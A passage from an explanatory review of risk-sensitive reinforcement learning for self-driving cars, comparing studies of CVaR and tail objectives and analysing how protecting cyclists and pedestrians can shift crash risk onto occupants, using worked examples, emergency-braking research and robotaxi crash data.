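| WCPG at 60% | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| WCPG at 100% | 8–18% | 76–92% |
| DDPG | 1–5% | 95–99% |

At the most cautious setting (2%), the car avoided nearly all collisions by almost never merging. The paper describes the success rate as remaining high, which is true for the left turns but not for the merges. Counting only collisions would favor the 2% setting, even though DDPG completed nearly every merge with a few more crashes.

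The tail shares are also doubtful. Like the first version of WCSAC, WCPG treats returns as normally distributed, but for a tail share α its printed formula uses α where it needs the normal quantile Φ⁻¹(α). The formula therefore gives the average of the worst Φ(α) of returns instead of the worst α. If the experiments used this formula, the "2%" setting covered the worst 51% of returns and the "100%" setting the worst 84%. The settings would still run from more to less cautious, but over a much narrower range than labelled.

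Later projects kept the idea but replaced the bell curve with quantiles. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) combined a quantile critic with an ensemble, so that a simulated car at intersections with blocked views could trade risk against time and recognise situations it hadn't trained for. RUDC uses a similar combination. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applied tail-averse training to a small physical rally car. It used CVaR with an ensemble of critics to teach the car to drive fast off-road, and gradually raised the limits on the car's actions as it learned. The car crashed less during training, but it was a scale model with no passengers and no traffic around it.

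The later work supports the basic finding of 2019 that a tail objective can prevent collisions with only a modest increase in time. It also supports the warning from WCPG's merges that a policy can freeze at its most cautious settings. RUDC did so too, seven years later and with a much better critic.

### Is it the tail, or a better risk signal?

A policy might crash less because its training emphasizes the worst outcomes, or because its training provides more information about danger. *Balancing Progress and Safety*, the 2025 paper by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, is a useful comparison because it uses no tail measure. Its reward includes a penalty that grows as the car gets into riskier positions around other vehicles, so training signals danger long before a collision. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, collision rates were 21% lower on average than with other rewards,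 and the car made more progress along its route. That reduction is not far below the 28–31% for RUDC without its filter, although the simulators, baselines and measures differ too much for a precise comparison.

In the RUDC experiments, the reward already includes a penalty for coming close to other vehicles. Assuming that the baselines trained on the same reward, the difference between them and RUDC can't come from a richer risk signal. But two other baselines in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* use a separate cost that rises with closeness, and neither has a tail objective:

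| Method, random destinations | Violations | Stuck | Completed trips | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost (Lagrange multiplier) | 12.4% | 13.1% | 74.5% | 7.6 m/s |
| Learned correction of costly actions | 11.5% | 0.0% | 88.5% | 8.7 m/s |
| CVaR of the worst 25%, no filter | 10.1% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 7.8 m/s |

CVaR clearly did better than the limit on average cost, which left the car stuck in one trip in eight. It did barely better than the learned correction, a network layer that adjusts each action until its predicted cost falls below a limit, and the correction was faster. The two were also close in the dense left turns, where the correction had violations in 16.5% of drives and CVaR in 15.5%.

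The WCPG researchers first tried raising the collision penalty from 50 to as much as 1,000 while training on the average outcome, but the car often didn't attempt the manoeuvre at all. They took this as a reason to use CVaR. However, their cautious CVaR settings had the same problem in the merging task, so the experiment doesn't show that a tail objective prevents overcautious driving.

The comparison by Bernhard and colleagues is the best evidence that the tail itself matters, because the network, the reward and the test drives were identical. But some of the gain may have come from compensating for a poorly trained critic. A full answer would require training the same policy with all four combinations of risk signal (sparse or dense) and objective (average or tail), which none of these experiments did.

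### Fewer collisions, of unknown severity

RUDC, WCPG and Bernhard and colleagues' policy all use a fixed collision penalty, so a tail objective makes the car more averse to collisions of every kind, but not to severe ones in particular. Meng and colleagues' planner penalises larger shortfalls in distance more heavily, but distance is not a measure of injury.

| Study | Where CVaR acts | What fell | Price | Severity measured? |
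|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, without filter | Policy training, worst 25% | Violations, 14.6% to 10.1% | Speed down 6% | No |
| *RiSE-Drive* | Ranking of paths, worst 20% | Shortfall in collision score, 1.1 to 0.5 points (0.7 to 0.5 from risk ranking) | Progress score down 0.4 points | No |
| Meng and colleagues | Path adjustment, worst of ten futures | Colliding plans, 3.71% to 0.96% (mostly from other components) | None on Waymo data; less distance on Argoverse 2 | No |
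| Bernhard and colleagues | Choice of action, worst 70% | Collisions, 1.68% to 0.70% | Crossing time up 20% | No |
| *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, left turn | Policy training, nominal worst 2% | Collisions, 15% to 0% | Slower turns; in changed merges, almost none completed | No |

Fewer collisions usually mean less total harm, unless the remaining ones are more violent. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so if all of RUDC's violations were collisions, the remaining impacts would have to be 20% faster for total impact energy to stay the same after a 31% reduction. For the larger reduction that Bernhard and colleagues found, they would have to be about 55% faster. There is no sign that this happened, but impact speed is easy to record in a simulator, and reporting it, as Rowe and colleagues did for DrivoR, would show whether it did.

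The experiments also don't distinguish harm to the car's occupants from harm to people outside it. Each reports one pooled figure for collisions or violations. The simulations in RUDC, WCPG and Bernhard and colleagues include no pedestrians or cyclists, only other vehicles.

No robotaxi company appears to have stated publicly that it trains its deployed driving software on CVaR, an upper quantile or another tail measure. Some publish crash and mileage figures, but readers can't infer the training objective from them, because a low crash rate could also come from a heavy penalty on average outcomes, hand-written safety rules or a careful choice of roads.

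## How could protecting people outside the car put its occupants at more risk?

A car can protect a cyclist or pedestrian by braking or steering away, but either manoeuvre can make a collision with other traffic more likely. A change in behaviour that lowers one group's risk and raises another's is called risk transfer. Whether a tail penalty causes risk transfer depends on whose harm the penalty counts and which other manoeuvres are available.

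### Four ways for the risk to reach the occupants

A car that gives a cyclist more room can put its own occupants at more risk by moving closer to oncoming traffic. Suppose a car at 14 m/s (50 km/h) overtakes a cyclist riding at 5 m/s, so the closing speed is 9 m/s. If the car moves out and meets an oncoming car also travelling at 14 m/s, the closing speed is 28 m/s. If the two cars have equal mass and collide, each changes speed by 14 m/s. The occupants are better protected than the cyclist, but a wider pass makes hitting the cyclist at 9 m/s less likely and a head-on crash at 28 m/s more likely.

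Braking hard to protect a pedestrian can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 14 m/s. Braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in about 12 m, but braking at 4 m/s² takes 24.5 m, which is too far to protect the pedestrian. A second car follows 15 m behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², so it needs 35 m to stop. It avoids the first car if that car brakes gently, but hits it at about 10 m/s if it brakes hard.

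Swerving off the road replaces one collision with another. A tree doesn't move, so a car that hits one at 14 m/s loses all of that speed in the impact, the same loss as in the head-on crash above.

The longer a car waits in a junction, the more likely another vehicle is to hit it. If the chance of being hit is the same in every second, a car that waits for 30 seconds instead of five has six times the risk. Cars running the policies that froze in simulation would face this risk on a real road. Other road users also have to get round a stopped car, so some of the added risk can fall on the cyclists whom the caution is meant to protect.

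### One cyclist, three manoeuvres

In this invented example, a car comes up behind a cyclist and can pass closely, pass with more room or stay behind. The counts are per 10,000 encounters.

| | Narrow pass | Wide pass | Following behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with the cyclist | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Harm to the cyclist in each | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Crashes that hurt the occupants | 1, oncoming | 8, oncoming | 6, from behind |
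| Harm to the occupants in each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cyclist's CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Occupants' CVaR, worst 0.1% | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The calculation selects the worst 0.1%, or ten encounters, separately for each group. In the narrow pass, for example, the occupants' ten worst are one crash with a harm of 0.5 and nine encounters without harm, for an average of 0.05.

A penalty on the cyclist's CVaR alone favours following, which leaves both groups nearly safe, with a CVaR of 0.12 for the cyclist and 0.06 for the occupants. But following takes time. If λ is the weight on the cyclist's CVaR, the car follows only while the penalty for delay is less than (0.32 − 0.12)λ, or 0.20λ. Above that, it takes the wide pass, which cuts the cyclist's tail risk by 60% compared with the narrow pass but multiplies the occupants' by eight.

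The ordinary reward usually includes a collision penalty too, but that wouldn't prevent the transfer of risk to the occupants here. The wide pass has 12 collisions in total and the narrow pass has 21, so a fixed penalty per collision also favours the wide pass.

### When one group's gain is the other's loss

A manoeuvre is on the frontier if no available alternative is at least as safe for everyone and safer for someone. When the car can follow, the wide pass is not on the frontier, because following is safer for both the cyclist and the occupants. When following would cause too much delay, only the two passes remain and both are on the frontier, so switching from one to the other makes one group safer and the other less safe.

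In general, a policy on the frontier can protect one group more only by putting the other at more risk, but a policy off the frontier can be changed to help both, often by slowing down. A car that has slowed from 14 to 10 m/s can stop in 12.5 m, about the distance the faster car needed for its hard stop, by braking at only 4 m/s². A follower who has also slowed to 10 m/s can then stop without hitting it.

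Moving between options on the frontier can lower one party's risk by much more than it raises the other's. The narrow pass is slightly safer for the occupants than following, so switching from it to following also transfers risk to them. But this switch lowers the cyclist's CVaR by 0.68 and raises the occupants' by only 0.01. Switching from the narrow pass to the wide one lowers the cyclist's by 0.48 and raises the occupants' by 0.35.

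The frontier also depends on whether the designer counts travel time as a third objective. The wide pass is worse than following for both groups but faster, so counting time would put it back on the frontier. In this example, the interests of the cyclist and the occupants seriously conflict only when the designer is unwilling to make the car wait.

### Whose harm counts in the penalty

A designer could instead penalise the pooled CVaR, the CVaR of total harm. If no encounter harms both the cyclist and the occupants, the ten worst encounters in the wide pass are the four collisions with the cyclist and six of the eight oncoming crashes. The pooled CVaR is then (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.5)/10 = 0.62 for the wide pass, 0.80 for the narrow pass and 0.18 for following.

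A further option is to penalise the cyclist's CVaR and put a separate cap on the occupants'. A cap of 0.10 permits the narrow pass and following but excludes the wide pass. The three designs compare as follows:

| Design | Follows if the delay costs less than | Otherwise chooses | Cyclist's CVaR then | Occupants' CVaR then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist-only penalty | 0.20λ | Wide pass | 0.32 | 0.40 |
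| Pooled penalty | 0.44λ | Wide pass | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Cyclist penalty with occupant cap of 0.10 | 0.68λ | Narrow pass | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The pooled penalty makes the car accept more than twice as much delay before it overtakes, but when it does, the occupants' risk is just as high as under the cyclist-only penalty. The cap prevents that increase in the occupants' risk. It also makes the car follow the cyclist for the longest time, because the only faster manoeuvre it permits is the narrow pass, which is very dangerous for the cyclist. When the delay outweighs that danger, the car takes the narrow pass, which results in seven fewer oncoming crashes but 16 more collisions with the cyclist than the wide pass.

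The level of the cap matters a great deal. A designer might require that the occupants be no worse off than in the narrow pass, which means a cap of 0.05. That also excludes following, leaving only the narrow pass. The cyclist's CVaR is then 0.80 instead of 0.12, while the occupants' is only 0.01 lower.

The pooled penalty has another weakness, which is that its tail covers only the ten worst encounters. If the wide pass led to 80 oncoming crashes instead of eight, its pooled CVaR would still be 0.62. The car would still choose it over the narrow pass, although its total harm would be 43.2 per 10,000 encounters, compared with 16.5 for the narrow pass. The occupants' own CVaR would rise to 0.50, so capping that value at 0.10 would still rule out the wide pass.

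The pooled result also depends on whose harm is counted, and the example has so far left out the people in the oncoming car. If they also suffer a harm of 0.5 in each crash, the pooled CVaR becomes 0.82 for the narrow pass and 0.96 for the wide one, so the narrow pass now has the lower penalty. The wide pass still has the lower average harm, with a total of 11.2 against 17 for the narrow pass.

Adding the two groups' CVaRs with a heavier weight on the occupants is a compromise between pooling and a cap. If following the cyclist isn't an option, the wide pass scores better until the occupants' weight exceeds about 1.4. If the designer weighted average harm instead, that threshold would be about 3.7. The thresholds differ because the worst 0.1% covers only ten of the narrow pass's 20 collisions with the cyclist, so CVaR understates how much the wide pass helps. A designer therefore can't simply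 reuse a weight chosen for average harm with CVaR.

### Rear-end crashes and automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking gives an early real-world test of whether harder braking puts occupants at more risk, because it makes a car stop harder for whatever is in front of it. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police-reported crashes from 22 American states between 2010 and 2014. For two of the systems, which were optional, it compared cars of the same models with and without them. For the low-speed system, which was standard on two Volvo models, it compared those models with similar cars from other makers.

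| System | Rate of hitting a vehicle in front | Rate of being hit from behind |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | −27% | −13% |
| Automatic braking up to 19 mph, no warning | −43% | −12% |
| Warning plus automatic braking at higher speeds | −50% | +20% |

The bottom row shows what risk transfer would look like. Cars with the most capable system rear-ended half as many vehicles, and the rate of such crashes with injuries to third parties fell by 59%. But other drivers rear-ended these cars more often. If both kinds of crash were equally common to begin with, each car would be in 15% fewer rear-end crashes overall.

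The other two rows make the explanation less certain. The low-speed system also brakes abruptly, without warning the driver, yet cars with it were hit from behind less often. Hard braking may matter more at higher speeds, but people who pay for optional safety equipment may also drive differently or in different traffic. The 20% figure also covers only the number of crashes, not how badly they hurt the occupants.

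Later studies don't settle the question, because they look at the car that does the hitting. Cicchino and Kidd (2024), in *Are front crash prevention systems less effective at preventing rear-end crashes*, studied more than 160,000 two-vehicle rear-end crashes to compare the benefit for different kinds of vehicle in front. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* (2023), a study of pickup trucks, measures crashes in which the truck hits another vehicle relative to crashes in which another vehicle hits the truck from behind. This method assumes that the system doesn't affect the second kind. If it cut the first by 40% and raised the second by 20%, the ratio would be 0.6/1.2, which would look like a 50% reduction. (The pickup study also compares crash rates per registered vehicle, which avoids this problem.)

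### Robotaxi crashes by type

Robotaxis provide newer evidence about the channels, but not about tail penalties, because their training objectives are undisclosed. The available comparisons are also with human drivers rather than with a less cautious version of the same car. A robotaxi could have fewer crashes of every type than human drivers and still be hit from behind more often than it would be if its designers gave less weight to protecting pedestrians.

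*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis up to the end of 2024. Operators had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

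Waymo's own safety data cover 271 million miles up to June 2026. They compare its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table gives the crash types closest to three of the channels, followed by collisions with cyclists and pedestrians:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes in Teoh and colleagues' study | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) | Waymo's data, expected for human drivers and actual |
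|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 3 | 0.45 (0.14–1.38) | 13 and 9, airbag deployed |
| Hit from behind by one other vehicle | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) | 169 and 88, with injury, either vehicle in front |
| Fixed object or single vehicle | 1 (fixed object) | 0.15 (0.02–1.09) | 72 and 2, single vehicle, with injury |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 65 and 9, with injury |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 93 and 7, with injury |

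There is fairly strong evidence that Waymo's cars don't regularly endanger their occupants by swerving off the road to protect others. If they did, single-vehicle crashes should be common, but such crashes almost never cause injuries.

The evidence on head-on crashes is much weaker. There were nine with a deployed airbag when 13 would be expected, which is not a statistically significant reduction. Teoh and colleagues found five police-reportable head-on crashes across all operators and didn't judge the automated car to be the main contributor in any of them. So there is little sign that robotaxis cause such crashes by pulling out into oncoming traffic, but there are too few crashes to rule out a modest increase.

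Crashes from behind are the most common of these. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars hit other vehicles from behind at a rate 91% lower than human drivers did, but were hit from behind at a rate only 40% lower. In Waymo's newer data, front-to-rear crashes make up about half of its cars' injury crashes, compared with about a sixth in the human benchmark. A smaller reduction in being hit from behind is to be expected, because an automated car has nearly full control over whether it hits the car in front and much less over whether an inattentive driver hits it. Hard braking could also be cancelling out part of the benefit.

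Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied federal crash reports from all operators. In the more serious rear-end crashes involving driverless cars, the automated car hit another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit. For human drivers, the two are equally common. Jang considers whether abrupt braking could distort this ratio and argues that there is no sign of this in the data, because robotaxis were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. That isn't strong evidence, since a car that is braking hard can be hit before it stops.

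The crash descriptions are also one-sided, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact indicated that it was the automated car, the model's answer matched in only seven. Jang's ratio relies on the points of contact, but Teoh and colleagues worked from the descriptions. Human readers may judge the descriptions better than the model did, but they had the same one-sided accounts.

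Taken together, the robotaxi figures fit the rule about the frontier. Teoh and colleagues point out that the human benchmark includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Such driving is far from the frontier, so a car that avoids it can be safer for everyone without transferring risk from one group to another. The emergency-braking study is the better test of whether stopping harder shifts risk to the occupants, because it compares mostly similar cars with and without one added system, although its data are more than a decade old.

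The two sources seem to disagree about cyclists, but they measure different things. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher collision rate than for human drivers, though from only three crashes, while Waymo's data show 86% fewer cyclist crashes with injuries. Small numbers can't fully explain the difference, because Waymo's ratio of 0.14 lies outside the earlier study's interval. Teoh and colleagues also counted crashes without injury, and they note that operators must report very minor contacts with cyclists that would seldom appear in police records. Waymo counts only crashes with injuries, raises the human benchmark to allow for unreported ones, and adjusts it for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

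### Who was hurt

Crash types show which channel was involved, but not who was hurt. Waymo records the worst injury suffered by anyone in the crash, inside or outside its car. It says that a measure focused on its own occupants could miss injuries to others, and that the federal reports give only the highest severity, not the number of people injured. In a September 2026 post, Waymo took 841 fewer injury crashes to mean that at least 841 people avoided injury, assuming at least one injured person per crash. Those people could be passengers, cyclists or people in other cars.

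Airbag data provide a partial answer. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed were 82% rarer for Waymo cars than for human drivers, and crashes in which the car's own airbag deployed were 95% rarer. The car's own airbag deployed in about a sixth of Waymo's airbag crashes, compared with about two thirds of human drivers'. This is the opposite of a transfer of risk to the occupants. However, frontal airbags generally don't deploy when a car is hit from behind, so this measure largely misses rear-end crashes, the most common kind in which such a transfer could occur.

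Many robotaxis also travel empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, 31 involved an empty car. In Jang's data, someone was injured in 44% of the more serious driverless crashes with a passenger on board and 14% of those with an empty car. The gap suggests that passengers account for many of the injuries, although occupied cars may also travel on different roads, at different times and at higher speeds. An injury rate per mile that includes empty cars therefore understates the risk to passengers. Correcting the rate would require the number of miles driven with passengers, which is not public.

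The figures are least useful for judging the risk of waiting. Jang found that driverless cars were stationary in 65% of their same-direction sideswipes, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. In crashes between vehicles on straight crossing paths, the shares were 20% and 0.4%. Some of the stationary driverless cars may have been waiting in exposed places, but others may have stopped just in time to make the crash less severe.

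A 2026 opinion article on Streetsblog points out that crash statistics miss hazards such as robotaxis that block bike lanes. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars but leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo car. If a cyclist swerves around a stopped Waymo and another driver hits the cyclist, the comparison doesn't count the collision.

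## What do simulations show about who bears the risk?

Researchers can simulate the same car in the same traffic twice and change only whose risk it counts. Li and Okhrin made this comparison with a learned policy. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, made it with a planner that does not learn a policy. In the main results of both studies, counting other people's risk made those people safer. The car's occupants became safer in most of Li and Okhrin's main comparisons but less safe in the main comparisons by Tolksdorf and colleagues.

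Neither study penalises an upper quantile or CVaR, so both leave open what a tail penalty would do.

### The cost terms and what they reward

Li and Okhrin call their system EthicAR and base its cost on the planner of Geisslinger and colleagues. That planner scores paths by total risk, the position of the worst-off person, equality between people, responsibility for the danger, and a bound on any one person's risk. EthicAR keeps the first three in this form:

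$$J=3.33\,(J_B+J_E+J_M)$$

*J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk of everyone in the scene, and *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between any two of them. *J*<sub>M</sub> is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a power of at least 1.

*J*<sub>M</sub> is the closest thing in EthicAR to a worst-case measure. It weights a remote chance of serious injury far more heavily than a likely bump, even when the two risks are equal. But training limits the expected total cost, so *J*<sub>M</sub> is still averaged over drives.

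Suppose the occupants and an oncoming driver each have a risk of 0.01, a cyclist has a risk of 0.07, and the greatest possible harm is 0.5. The average risk is 0.03 and the average difference is 0.04. With an exponent of 1, the cost of that step is 3.33 × (0.03 + 0.04 + 0.5), or about 1.9. The harm term accounts for nearly 90% of it.

Li and Okhrin compare this "ethical" cost with a "selfish" cost, which is ten times the average risk that other road users pose to the ego vehicle. If that average is 0.01 in the same scene, the selfish cost is only 0.1.

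The equality term can also work against the occupants. If their risk *a* is lower than the cyclist's risk *b*, and nobody else is present, the first two terms add up to

$$\frac{a+b}{2}+(b-a)=1.5\,b-0.5\,a$$

Raising the occupants' risk therefore lowers the sum of the two terms, even if the cyclist is no safer. With *b* at 0.04, the sum falls from 0.06 to 0.045 as *a* rises from 0 to 0.03. In a scene with any number of people, raising the safest person's risk has the same effect. Few manoeuvres endanger the occupants and change nothing else, and EthicAR's reward has a separate collision penalty that works against this effect. But if two manoeuvres are equally safe for the cyclist, these two terms favour the one that is worse for the occupants. A bound on individual risk would limit the harm, but EthicAR leaves it out.

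According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo objected in 2023 that Geisslinger and colleagues, who developed the original planner, had taken some ethical principles out of context, and that the principles can directly conflict in some scenarios. The sum above is an example of such a conflict, because the average risk rises while the inequality falls.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add their own objection that the planner estimates everyone's risk from the car's viewpoint and ignores asymmetries between road users. This goes too far on severity, since the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist a far larger change of speed than the car that hits them. The objection is fair about uncertainty, because a driver may not know what a car in the blind spot is about to do, even if the driver of that car can see them clearly.

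### A learned policy with a limit on average cost

EthicAR's policy chooses a target speed, a target position across the road and a time of up to two seconds for reaching them. Conventional control software turns these choices into a smooth path. Li and Okhrin trained the policy on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested it on 75 others. They used three limits on the expected cost and trained a selfish and an ethical version for each. The version of their paper from August 2025 gives these average risks:

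| Cost limit | Ego risk, selfish | Ego risk, ethical | Others' risk, selfish | Others' risk, ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.041 ± 0.014 | 0.029 ± 0.016 | 0.099 ± 0.070 | 0.071 ± 0.074 |
| 0.75 | 0.044 ± 0.023 | 0.031 ± 0.017 | 0.157 ± 0.131 | 0.088 ± 0.088 |
| 1.0 | 0.025 ± 0.011 | 0.031 ± 0.012 | 0.119 ± 0.116 | 0.099 ± 0.076 |

The ethical version posed less risk to others at every limit. It also posed less risk to the ego vehicle at the two stricter limits, and Li and Okhrin conclude from this that accounting for other people's safety protects the ego vehicle too. At the loosest limit, however, the selfish version was safer for the ego vehicle.

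Both versions were far safer than a policy trained on the reward alone, which had an ego risk of 0.082 and a risk to others of 0.398. At a limit of 0.6, the selfish version reduced other people's risk by about 91% as much as the ethical version did. Most of the benefit to people outside the car therefore came from having any risk cost, even one that ignored them.

The figures after the ± signs are presumably standard deviations, but the August text doesn't say whether they describe variation between scenarios or between training runs. Overlapping standard deviations don't rule out a real difference between averages. If they describe variation between the 75 scenarios, the ego-risk gap of 0.012 at the strictest limit is about five standard errors and the gap in the opposite direction at the loosest limit is about three, so the choice of test scenarios doesn't explain either gap.

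Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. Tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.6 raised the selfish version's ego risk from 0.025 to 0.041, even though its cost measures only ego risk. This unintended increase is larger than any gap in ego risk between the selfish and ethical versions.

Li and Okhrin also trained three simpler agents in both versions. One had no prioritised replay, one had no memory of earlier steps, and one treated the cost as a penalty in the reward instead of a constraint. Together with EthicAR, this makes ten selfish–ethical pairs:

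| Effect of switching from selfish to ethical | Pairs, all agents | Pairs, EthicAR only |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups safer | 3 | 2 |
| Others safer, ego vehicle less safe | 2 | 1 |
| Ego vehicle safer, others less safe | 1 | 0 |
| Both groups less safe | 4 | 0 |

Li and Okhrin attribute the simpler agents' odd results to ineffective training. The training runs they show give this some support, since only the full EthicAR stayed within the limit. But excluding the simpler agents leaves only three pairs as evidence about occupants, and one of them shows the opposite result.

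The comparison within each pair is also uneven. Both versions had the same limit, but the ethical cost of a given scene is usually much higher (1.9 against 0.1 in the cyclist example). A limit of 0.6 therefore forces the ethical version to drive more cautiously. Its lower ego risk could come from this extra caution and have little to do with counting the risk to others. A fairer test would adjust the limits until both versions made equally fast progress, but the August text reports neither travel times nor completed routes for the 75 test scenarios.

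### What EthicAR's risk figures measure

The risk figures are useful for comparing policies but are not probabilities of harm. The software estimates the probability of a collision by first checking whether the car and another road user would overlap if both followed their expected paths. If they wouldn't, it sets the probability to zero, so a planned path that passes a cyclist with 20 cm to spare would have an estimated risk of zero.

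If the two would overlap, the estimate depends on the car's distance from the centre of the other person's predicted positions, relative to the uncertainty of the prediction. At the centre, the estimate is always 100%. For example, if the prediction of a cyclist's position has a standard deviation of 5 m in each direction, the chance that the cyclist is within 2 m of the centre is only about 8%, but the software would still estimate a 100% chance of collision for a car whose planned path crosses the centre.

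Li and Okhrin used a neural network to predict the paths of vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they used the path each person actually took, with random noise added. This makes the people who are hardest to predict look easier to predict than they would be on a road. The results also combine pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers in one figure for "others", so they don't show how much of the improvement went to vulnerable road users.

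Li and Okhrin looked at dangerous moments separately. At each step they recorded the shortest time to collision with another vehicle (how long until the two would hit each other at their current speeds and directions) and the highest risk to anyone outside the car. They counted a moment as critical if the time was under two seconds and the risk was above 0.25. At a cost limit of 0.6, the ethical version had three critical moments, the selfish version had more, and the policy trained on the reward alone had the most.

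This is the best sign in the study that EthicAR's advantage extends to severe situations, but it covers only the risk to others. Besides the three critical moments for other people, the ethical version could have had any number for its own occupants.

In one recorded scene, similar to the earlier cyclist example, the car was behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The policy trained on the reward alone and the agents without replay or memory tried to overtake with very little room. EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, and the highest risk to others was about 0.1. In another scene, the car had right of way over a vehicle turning onto its road. EthicAR let the vehicle go first, while two of the other agents hit it.

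In both scenes, EthicAR protected other people by driving more patiently, and it didn't shift risk to its occupants by entering the oncoming lane. But Li and Okhrin picked these scenes as illustrations, so the scenes can't show how often the car protected others without shifting risk to its occupants.

### The November 2025 version

Li and Okhrin changed the title and the experiments in the next version. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (Li and Okhrin, 2025), dated 7 November, uses two interactive benchmarks and five training runs with different random seeds. According to its abstract, the policy had 25–45% fewer conflicts than other methods at matched rates of task success, and comfort measures stayed within 5%.

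Matching the success rates addresses one of the main weaknesses of the August comparison, because a policy can't look safer by failing to reach its destination. But the 25–45% reduction is in how often conflicts happen and doesn't measure their severity. The abstract claims lower risk to others while "maintaining ego performance and comfort", but gives no figure for the occupants' risk. It mentions more frequent replay of high-risk events but neither an upper quantile nor CVaR. The risk figures in the table above come from the August experiments and can't be combined with the November result.

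### A planner that takes two viewpoints

The planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues repeatedly chooses the path with the lowest total penalty over the next two seconds. The penalty accounts for deviations from the intended route and speed, the road layout, the effort of steering and accelerating, and risk. A neural network predicts how the other vehicles will move, but the rule for choosing the path is hand-written.

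Tolksdorf and colleagues tested a planner with three different objectives. The planner defines risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculates it separately from the viewpoint of the car and of each other road user. The egoistic version minimises the risk from the car's viewpoint, the altruistic version the average risk from the other road users' viewpoints, and the collective version the mean of the two.

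Tolksdorf and colleagues ran all three planners on 683 scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a Californian highway. How well other drivers can predict an automated car's path is largely unknown, so they tried three assumed levels of uncertainty in those predictions. At a merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the assumed uncertainty was low, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when it was higher.

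Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4–22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7%. These are percentages of different amounts, so they can't be subtracted from each other. The combined risk was no higher than under the egoistic planner at any uncertainty level.

The altruistic planner had the worst combined risk. It put the car at much greater risk, and outside the T-junctions it didn't consistently protect others much better than the collective planner did. Its driving also varied greatly with the assumed uncertainty:

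| | Egoistic | Collective | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled, T-junctions | 52.3 m | 51.7–52.0 m | 46.4–51.2 m |
| Distance to nearest road user, T-junctions | 4.1 m | 4.1–4.2 m | 3.6–4.0 m |
| Distance travelled, merges | 92.6 m | 91.6–94.2 m | 91.0–99.7 m |
| Distance to nearest road user, merges | 9.3 m | 9.1–9.5 m | 7.8–9.6 m |

At the merges, the altruistic car travelled furthest and came closest to other road users, measured from centre to centre, when its risk estimate assumed that they could predict its movements well. That assumption lowered its estimate of their risk, and its objective gave no weight to its own uncertainty about them. A penalty that counts only other people's risk therefore doesn't guarantee gentle driving, because nothing else in the objective compensates if the estimate of that risk is too low.

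The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and didn't react to the car. On a real road, a driver would usually brake if an egoistic car turned in front of them or an altruistic car stopped ahead of them, so the simulations probably exaggerate the risk in both cases. The planner also ignores collisions between other road users. If the car forces a driver to brake hard and a third vehicle hits that driver from behind, the results show no increase in anyone's risk.

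The study provides little evidence about cyclists and pedestrians, because the scenes that Tolksdorf and colleagues describe in their results involve only other vehicles. Their severity measure is based on kinetic energy, and they kept it similar from both viewpoints because a full change of perspective would have made the two risks hard to compare. The difference between the viewpoints therefore comes mostly from who can predict whom, and little from who is better protected. They expect a more suitable severity model to make the risks more unequal.

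They compare the collective planner's behaviour with that of human drivers, who also accept some risk for the benefit of others. In a representative German survey by Krügel, participants shown traffic situations on a screen were willing to take some risk themselves to help other road users. This supports the idea, but the survey measured opinions about what automated cars should do, not how the participants drive.

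### Why the effect on the occupants differs

Expressed as percentage changes from the version that counts only the car's own risk, the two sets of results are:

| Comparison | Occupants' risk | Others' risk |
|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, limit 0.6 (August 2025) | −29% | −28% |
| EthicAR, limit 0.75 (August 2025) | −30% | −44% |
| EthicAR, limit 1.0 (August 2025) | +24% | −17% |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues, collective planner | +7.5% to +8.7% | −8.4% to −22.3% |

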